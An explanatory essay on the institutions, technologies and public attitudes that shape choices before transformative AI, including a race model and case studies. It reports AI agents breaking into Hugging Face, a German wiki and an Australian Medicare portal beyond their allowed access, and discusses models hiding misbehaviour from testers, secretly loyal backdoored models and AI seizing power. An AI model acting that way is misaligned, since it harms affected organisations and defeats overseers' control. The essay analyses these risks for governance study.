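# Humanity's strategic position before transformative AI: institutions, technologies and public opinion

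## What a strategic position is and what it is made of

Humanity's strategic position on artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of institutions, technologies and public attitudes that determine what choices people have at a given time. It matters most before transformative AI, which is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether or not it matches humans at everything. Companies and governments will have to respond to such AI largely with what they have when it arrives, and some of that takes years to build.

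Suppose a company has trained a new AI model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), and its testers find that the model can break into a power grid's control systems without expert help. In one possible world, a national regulator employs engineers who can repeat the test within a week, and the law lets the regulator hold back the release. Monitoring equipment in large data centres shows whether rival companies or countries are training something similar, so the company can wait without losing its lead. Voters have followed the issue for years and support a minister who orders a delay.

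In a world without any of this, a company with the same model would call a ministry where nobody could interpret the test results. It could not prove to its competitors that it had paused, or find out whether they had. Few voters would have thought about the matter. The managers might be just as conscientious, but they could do little except release the model or hold it back until somebody else released a similar one.

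The danger on the day of discovery is identical, but the room to manoeuvre differs. Room to manoeuvre is the set of responses that people could carry out in time. An international halt to training, for example, is one of these responses only if governments are willing to sign, inspectors can tell whether the signatories comply, and there is enough time left to arrange it.

*Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 essay about a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a similar comparison on a larger scale. The proposal starts from roughly the same timeline as the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with the world heading for a badly controlled intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI does the research that improves AI. But the United States has more foresight and determination than in *AI 2027*.

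### How large a change counts as transformative

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was then choosing priorities for the American funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first described it roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which a system can satisfy in any of three ways:

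- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It can drive the transition directly, as a sufficiently advanced surveillance system or autonomous weapon might.

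AI could be transformative without having the full range of human abilities. Karnofsky wanted a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, or superintelligence, which means AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. An AI system that could only read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might still speed up research enough to remake society.

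The bar is nonetheless very high. Open Philanthropy stressed in a later note how large a change it meant, to distinguish the term from looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution". The political scientist Allan Dafoe preferred a lower bar in *AI Governance* (2018). He counted any advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, because the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He conceded that a wider concept might draw attention away from the largest effects.

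In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) dealt with the ambiguity by distinguishing three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI affects most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI alters the basic measures of human progress and well-being, and only this level corresponds to Karnofsky's threshold. All three levels involve what they call practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could reverse even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They thought that existing surveillance tools could have narrowly transformative effects if governments used them widely enough.

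### Institutions, technologies and attitudes

An institution here is any body or standing rule that can make decisions or bind the people who make them. Regulators, courts and treaties qualify, and so do less official arrangements. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) count norms and arrangements from technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations as part of governance. A frontier developer, a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its day, is therefore also an institution, and its internal rule about testing before release may at times matter more than any statute.

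A strategic position does not include plans. Nor, for most purposes, does it include an agency that has a mandate but no staff who understand the subject. In a Boston Globe essay, *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (2026), Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that the most urgent need was a conversation between Washington and Beijing about shared dangers. He observed that this conversation did not yet exist because the two sides lacked the necessary trust. Informal contacts between the two countries' researchers and industry experts had begun, and these were part of the strategic position in April 2026, but the conversation between governments was still only a proposal.

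A technology is available if it works at the required scale by the time somebody needs it. A laboratory demonstration usually falls short of this. Dafoe notes that after Fleming discovered penicillin, it took about ten years for researchers to have a compelling proof of concept and for a major funder to see that it deserved serious money. Dafoe was discussing how hard it can be to recognise a transformative capability, but the delay applies equally to protective tools. The protective tools most directly relevant to agreements are those for verification, which means checking by technical or other means that a party keeps a rule.

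Other technologies take options away. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, nobody can recall the copies. Compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, can add options or remove them. A developer with more compute can move faster, but large data centres are also physical sites in known places, so inspectors know where to start.

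Public attitudes have two components that are often confused: opinion, which is what people think about an issue, and salience, which is how much the issue weighs with them when they vote or act. A voter may tell a pollster that AI companies need much stricter rules and then choose a candidate entirely on housing costs. If most voters are like that, they will accept regulation but won't punish a government for failing to regulate. A smaller group that will change its vote over AI can be much harder to ignore. Opinion and salience can also change at different speeds. A serious accident might raise salience within days while hardly altering the share of people who favour regulation. Dafoe's agenda touches on this when it asks what the "AI Sputnik" moments of various actors might be, a reference to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed the American public.

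### Where the idea comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which has a chapter titled "The strategic picture", the philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted readers to get their bearings well enough to know at least the general direction in which to head, which he admitted was not easy. He argued that policymakers can use funding and other instruments to influence when a technology appears, who develops it and in what context, and that all of these matter even if every important capability will eventually appear so long as research continues. He granted that premise for the sake of argument, in response to the view, common among scientists, that trying to steer technology is futile because somebody will build whatever is feasible. Bostrom then derived principles of technology strategy, including differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous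 ones.

That reply is why a strategic position is worth studying, since the "context" in which a technology arrives is largely the position at that moment. Bostrom also expected the position to improve in some respects over time. Countries might learn to coordinate better, and people might grow more used to thinking about global risks. But this was a hope about trends, and he noted that advances in surveillance or persuasion could make international coordination easier while also helping to entrench totalitarian regimes.

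Dafoe turned the subject into a research programme with three parts, which he explained by analogy with building a city. The technical landscape covers inputs and constraints, like the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the competing motives of those involved, like the city's developers, residents and businesses, and how they might harm one another or cooperate. Ideal governance is the master plan for what people would build together if they could. The first two parts describe a strategic position fairly well. The third describes the desired outcome instead, and having a good master plan does not mean that anyone can carry it out.

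To explain why the programme was needed, Dafoe imagined a leading laboratory concluding, a year after he was writing, that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in strategically important fields within 6 to 24 months. These fields might include cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. The laboratory would not know which abilities would come first, how they would interact or how hard it would be to make the systems safe. Dafoe sees governing AI as preparing for this situation and others with similar stakes.

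Dafoe also argued that the preparation should consist of building the right institutions. The risks Dafoe listed are entrenched totalitarian rule, war between great powers, AI systems that do not share human values, and a gradual erosion of values as everyone adapts to competition. All of these harm people other than those who cause them, so developers have too little reason of their own to prevent them. Dafoe wrote that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with such risks, and that dealing with them without those institutions might take a technical miracle.

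Institutions are more clearly necessary than sufficient. Dafoe counts norms and political arrangements as institutions, and it is hard to see how people could contain a harm that crosses borders without any of these. But a regulator cannot stop a training run it cannot detect, or certify a model as safe if nobody knows how to test for safety. In his agenda, Dafoe lists as an open question how far outsiders will be able to observe whether an AI system is safe, and says that oversight and verification agreements would depend on this. So the claim holds best if "the right institutions" includes the tools they need, which makes it partly a claim about technology.

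Karnofsky later offered nearcasting as a way to study people's actual position. It means trying to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky compares this to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up.

The main story in that essay resembles the second of the two worlds above. Companies test their models and train away the misbehaviour they find. Incidents become rarer, as far as anyone can tell. Someone at a leading company cites this decline as a reason to go ahead with a model ten times larger. A colleague objects that the training may only have made the systems better at avoiding detection. The company's researchers cannot settle the argument because they still have no reliable way to read what happens inside a model. The person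 arguing for the larger model mainly fears that a competitor will reach the market sooner.

The obvious weakness of nearcasting is that the approach of transformative AI will itself change the world, so today's institutions may be a poor guide to those of 2050. If such AI comes soon, however, the assumption that the world will be much like today's is roughly right, and people will also have the least time to build anything new. Nearcasting is also easy to repeat, and someone who does it every year can see which conclusions survived and which depended on circumstances that have since changed.

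### Whether the "before" period has ended

People who follow the field closely disagree about whether transformative AI is still to come. Reif's essay appeared on 28 April 2026, after the AI company Anthropic had announced its model Claude Mythos and described it as too dangerous for public release. Reif considered the debate settled and concluded that transformative AI had arrived, mainly because Mythos's successors would do much more than Mythos, whatever it could do. That is a good reason for urgency but weaker evidence that transformative AI has arrived, because Reif did not measure Mythos against either of Karnofsky's definitions.

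In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, took this as a historical claim that people can confirm only in retrospect, and settled on the term "proto-AGI". In Bauschard's view, Astra was a major advance in acting independently and using computers, but the public evidence did not show it outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

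By late November the case for arrival was stronger. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) listed results that AI systems had helped produce within ten days, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The article said the threshold had clearly been crossed, but added that human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the results. By that account, AI had not yet met Karnofsky's scientific criterion, which includes the word "unaided".

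Others put the important date in the future, but disagree widely about when. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results, and defined AGI strictly as AI that surpasses the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a human. Lee contrasts this with another prominent forecast, "AGI 2027", which came with no definition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that the meaning of AGI has shifted since it was a term for technical papers, so some of the disagreement about dates is probably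 about what the word means.

Better definitions would still not give a single date for the arrival of transformative AI. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It rises gradually, and no particular value marks the point at which AI becomes transformative. Even a system that was clearly capable enough would take time to have its effects. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, distinguishes the date on which somebody develops transformative AI from the date on which it transforms society. The group warns that the interval between them, when the AI is deployed, may be short, because people now adopt new technologies faster than in the past, and because AI agents pursuing their own goals would not have to wait for people to adopt them.

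An intelligence explosion would leave institutions even less time to adapt. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the scale with a thought experiment in which the last century's discoveries, from quantum theory to the atomic bomb, are compressed into a decade. Legislatures and treaty negotiators would have to do most of their work during such a period with the arrangements they had at the start.

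Until something like that happens, "before" ends at different times for different decisions. The choice of whether to publish an open-weight model is over within minutes of the upload, while the choice of how to tax the profits from AI may stay open for decades. Other decisions fall between these extremes because of path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives difficult or impossible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s and is still used although many now consider its layout inferior. Their test for irreversible change works here as well. A decision still belongs to the "before" period if a group with the will, knowledge and resources could reverse its consequences. By that standard, even Reif, who announced that transformative AI was here, did not think the period was over. Most of Reif's essay was about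 things that governments had yet to build, including an American expert panel that would report to Congress in about three months.

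## Which institutions can decide, and what they know

Anyone who wants to stop or delay a dangerous AI model needs the authority to do so, early warning of the danger, staff who can judge whether the warning is correct, and the ability to act in time. No institution is strong on all four. Frontier developers come closest, but others may need to check their conduct. The table compares the main holders of power as of early December 2026.

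| Holder of power | Authority over frontier AI | Information | Technical capacity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Can train, release, restrict or switch off their own models | More than anyone else, with large gaps | Highest | Hours, once managers know of a problem |
| Owners of compute | Can refuse or end service, within their contracts | Who uses how much, little about what for | High | Days to weeks |
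| US federal executive | Export controls, purchasing, emergency laws; no clear power to shut down a model | Voluntary testing, intelligence agencies | High in a few offices | Days, where a power exists |
| US Congress | Can pass laws, fund agencies and issue subpoenas | Hearings and letters | Low | Months to years |
| US states | Can pass safety and reporting laws, and sue | Some compulsory incident reports | Low | Months to years |
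| European Commission | Can evaluate models, order changes, restrict the EU market and fine | Compulsory documents and incident reports | Moderate, with few staff | Probably months |
| Chinese state | Formal checks before public release, wide informal control of companies | Company filings | Hard to judge from outside | Fast when the leadership agrees |
| UK government | No law specific to frontier models | Voluntary access to models | High | Fast at testing, slow at legislating |
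| Courts | Can issue binding orders, damages and sentences | Evidence the parties must hand over | Depends on expert witnesses | Usually years, days for emergency orders |
| International bodies | Little without the consent of states | Mostly public reports | Mixed | Slow |

### Developers and the people who control them

A frontier developer decides what to train, who gets access and when to switch a model off, and in most countries it needs no one's permission to do so. It is harder to tell who decides inside the company. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal had lost their seats. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the employees could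 take much of the company's value elsewhere.

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. A non-profit foundation now appoints the directors of the commercial company, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Control is clearer at some other developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through special shares, and Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, so outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders at either company.

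Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, and the company ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion. The offering covered only about a twentieth of the company. Anthropic had earlier created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the board. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. So the listing probably matters less for who runs Anthropic now than for who might make up that supermajority in several years. Anthropic must also now publish audited accounts and disclose material risks, which help investors value the shares but are a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

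Managers themselves can miss a great deal, and the power to switch off a model within the hour is of little use when they don't know there is a reason to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said the intrusion lasted for days and OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

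### The owners of compute

A handful of companies own most of the data centres that frontier developers use. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, which could total $740 billion. The same four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of the money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but few governments could match what they spend on AI alone.

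OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so a provider could in principle halt a training run by ending the service. The provider knows roughly how many chips a customer is using and how much electricity they draw, which is enough to notice a very large run, but it normally cannot see what the customer is training or whether the result is dangerous. It also has strong reasons not to intervene. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, and a company that cut off a customer would lose revenue, damage its own investment and probably end up in court. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also train their own models, so a rival would have grounds to suspect their motives if they cited safety.

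Compute owners are therefore more useful as targets for government regulation than as independent guardians. A state that wants to know about large training runs can question a few compute owners instead of searching for every developer.

### The United States

The US government has more power over chips than over models. The Commerce Department can block exports of advanced chips, and federal agencies can refuse to buy from a developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, examines models only when their developers agree. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers report very large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president facing an emergency might try to stretch such laws again, but developers could challenge this in court.

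The reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion showed that the executive branch had few clear powers over AI models. A White House official said that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or throttle dangerous models. A separate bipartisan bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The sponsors of both bills apparently thought the government lacked these powers.

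Congress could create these powers, and its committees can compel testimony, but individual members can only ask for information. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and the company declined to answer. In a follow-up letter, Casar complained that OpenAI had withheld information about what happened to the credentials and data its models took. He also asked whether the company would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had safeguards against a recurrence. He set a deadline of 15 September, but OpenAI would face no legal consequences for missing it.

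Fortune noted in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, generally gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition centres on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a website and hurts nobody can easily fall outside it. State attorneys general have other means of influence. Those of Delaware and California obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing its 2025 restructuring.

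### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, and The Next Web describe the powers, which come mainly from Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act:

- The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information. A company that refuses can receive a fine for the refusal alone.
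- It can obtain access to a model and evaluate it, with the help of outside experts if it wants. The main grounds are that the documents do not settle whether the company complies, or that the model may pose a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU.
- It can require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market.
- It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million.

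These powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model, so the powers take effect only if the Commission decides to intervene. The Commission cannot shut down a training run in Texas, but it can keep the resulting model off the EU market of some 450 million people. That is a serious threat to a company that wants European customers, but a weak one if the company plans to use the model only internally.

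The Commission also receives information that Washington does not. According to the Commission, providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the AI Office has been holding technical discussions with them since 2025. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents. Article 55 requires them to do this "without undue delay". The deadlines Fortune gives, 15 days or two for the most severe cases, come from a voluntary code of practice that most of these providers have signed. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. It would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reported the incident promptly.

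It is doubtful whether the AI Office has enough staff to use the information it receives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has also been cautious. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that it meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the July intrusion. The Commission has been less hesitant under other laws. In January 2026 it used the Digital Services Act to open a formal investigation into X over sexualised images from the Grok chatbot, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under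 the microscope* (2026).

The main legal dispute is over whether the Act covers research. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies had broken into outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. Their argument has a real basis in Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. On this reading, a developer whose internal prototype broke into a hospital's systems during an evaluation would have no obligations to the Commission under the Act.

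One reply is that the same article keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the law, and an agent loose on the internet is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and a developer whose agent escaped its sandbox could say that it had not intended a trial. A better reply is that developers must notify the Commission while a model is still in development, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover anything before release. Even so, a duty to notify the Commission about a model does not establish a duty to report what the model does in testing, and only a decision by the Commission and a ruling by the EU's courts can settle the matter. The Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, the first step towards such a ruling, as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report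 that Reuters relayed on 4 December.

### China and the United Kingdom

Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before they offer generative AI to the public in China. The rules focus heavily on political content and apply to public services, so they give officials less insight into models that a company uses only internally. The leadership can also pressure any domestic company without a specific law. The filings and most of the testing are not public, so it is hard for foreigners to know how much Chinese officials understand about the models.

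On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. This policy statement does not bind companies. A national AI law would need approval from the National People's Congress or its standing committee, and mandatory standards would have to go through a separate process.

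Britain is nearly the reverse case, with strong expertise and little legal power. Its AI Security Institute employs specialists who test frontier models, often before release, but developers grant access voluntarily and could withdraw it. In a speech on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The Compact has no signatories so far, and even if the G20 adopted it, it would probably be a political declaration that no court could enforce. According to Business Quarter, Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which leaves the institute without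 statutory powers for now.

### Courts and international bodies

Unlike most regulators, courts can order a company to stop at the request of private citizens. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported. The claim is ambitious and may well fail, but if the lawsuit gets past its early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which Casar could not do with a letter. But judges must wait for someone to bring a case, and they depend on rival experts to explain the technology.

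International bodies mostly collect information. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Hugging Face case, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, with a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. A monitor like this can reveal patterns among incidents that companies or journalists have already made public, but it has no means of finding others. The UN Security Council could in theory impose binding measures, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are, can each veto them.

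### A test of information: the Medicare breach

The June 2026 breach of a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is a useful test because the government has, unusually, published much of its correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards that public models usually have was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government appears to have noticed. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice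 about the Hugging Face intrusion on 24 July, it had no way of knowing that an OpenAI agent had already been inside an Australian government system.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, during a review of what the company described as billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. In the email, OpenAI offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

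News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI had not identified the breach, for at least 29 it knew but did not tell Australia, and for nine the news was moving through the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29 days to a parliamentary inquiry by saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he accepted that it should have given notice much sooner. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also traced part of the government's delay to procedures designed for malicious hackers. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the technical repair.

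Several institutions had powers that might have helped if they had known about the intrusion. OpenAI could have stopped the agent at once. Services Australia could have taken the portal offline or repaired it without a new law. The police could have investigated, but computer crime laws generally assume that a person intended the intrusion. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act until August, and the Act's disputed research exemption might have covered the agent anyway. Australia had no AI regulator and no rule requiring developers to report such incidents.

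On 10 November the government announced that it now plans both, along with penalties for companies that do not notify it "rapidly" and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Legislation is due in 2027. A duty to report would have shortened only part of the delay. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to tell Australia by 27 August, two weeks before it did, but would not have changed how many weeks passed before OpenAI found the breach.

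A regulator could not easily have found the breach itself. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search 50 petabytes of records for other breaches, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. No government has access to those records, and few could process them. The Rapid Review suggests secondments to frontier developers, which would give officials some of the expertise but would not by themselves give them access to the records. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society asked where the people to run independent tests and investigations would come from, and the November announcement did not really answer that.

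### How AI could free leaders from the people they need

So far the powers in this inventory have needed people to carry them out, and people can refuse, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. This need for cooperation is a nuisance but also a protection, because a president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers and officials to go along with it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, discusses the argument at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starting with how people stage coups without AI.

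The paper describes three ways this could happen. In the most open one, a leader replaces staff or soldiers with AI systems built to obey the leader. Each replacement may look like ordinary automation, but eventually too few people remain in the chain of command for a refusal to matter. The second way, secret loyalty, is harder to spot. Somebody inside a developer could train a model to serve customers normally but favour that person in critical situations. If the model then helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army that bought the systems might not know. The third way is exclusive access. A few executives or officials who alone control a much stronger model could use it to do the work of a huge staff on hacking, weapons design and political strategy, without hiring anyone who might reveal what they were doing.

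One objection is that armies will be slow to hand weapons to machines. The paper answers that a plotter need not automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces did not intervene. This only partly answers the objection, because even a small force of capable military robots would take years to build and would be hard to hide. The second and third routes seem more pressing because they depend less on hardware.

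AI could also make coups harder. Every copy of a model trained to refuse illegal orders would refuse them, and threats and bribes would not work on it. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models this way. But whoever controls the training can also undo it, so the protection depends on the checks on a small number of people. Outsiders also have no reliable way yet to confirm a model's loyalties.

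The danger that people will use AI to seize power overlaps with the danger that AI systems will seize it for themselves, so human plotters matter even to readers who worry more about the second. Someone who uses AI to take over a country has to give it real power, and can hardly ask the people being sidelined to supervise it. If the plotter has misjudged the system's loyalty, it may already have most of the power it needs to take over itself.

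Competition offers some reassurance, since a developer only a few months ahead of its rivals has little exclusive access to exploit. But an intelligence explosion could quickly widen that lead, as could a government that merged the leading projects into one. This complicates the case for stronger public control of AI. Bringing frontier development under one national authority might make it easier to slow down and to keep models away from criminals, but it would also reduce the number of people who know what the strongest model can do and put them all under the same chain of command. Davidson and colleagues would counter this by giving several parts of government access to the strongest systems and keeping records of how leaders use them, which would require sharing with more people the secrets that a central project would exist to protect.

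## How competition between developers limits each one's choices

A frontier developer can slow down without anyone's permission, but its managers have to consider what competitors will do in the meantime. If it spends three extra months testing a model, a rival may release a similar one first and win customers, investment and perhaps a lasting lead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take.

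- Each team has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Precautions therefore cost speed.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
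- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ (delta) and chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking pays only if

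s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before the follower has a reason to overtake. The leader has no reason to stop short of that level, since a lower s only makes a disaster more likely. So it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

The paper's abstract units can easily be converted into time. Suppose that full safety would delay a team by six months and that the leader is three months ahead, so Δ = 3/6 = 0.5. If e = 1, the leader can set s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If e = 0.5, the leader can set s = 1 and the risk is zero. With a lead of one month, the risk is 83% at e = 1 and 67% at e = 0.5. If the teams are exactly level, neither can take any precautions unless enmity is zero.

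Armstrong and colleagues assign every team the same level of enmity, e, but the derivation shows that the follower's enmity, not the leader's, limits how much safety the leader can choose. A leader can take more precautions if the follower is less afraid of losing.

The paper also covers larger races and races in which teams know less. Its formulas give the following risks of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2 (the range of possible skill is twice as wide as the advantage from dropping all precautions).

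| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When capabilities are public, the best two teams in a large field are likely to be closer in capability. When teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, each team in a large field has a smaller chance of winning, so it loses less by making its own victory dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

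Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the risk is never lower than when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Taking risks is worthwhile for a team that is weak or has a rival close to it, and a team without information cannot tell whether it is in either situation. They suggested that teams might sometimes do well to keep what they know secret, though they admitted that secrecy could undermine trust. They had more confidence in merging teams and in reducing enmity through joint projects or common aims.

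### What the model leaves out

The advice on secrecy is doubtful because teams in the model cannot watch each other and respond over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

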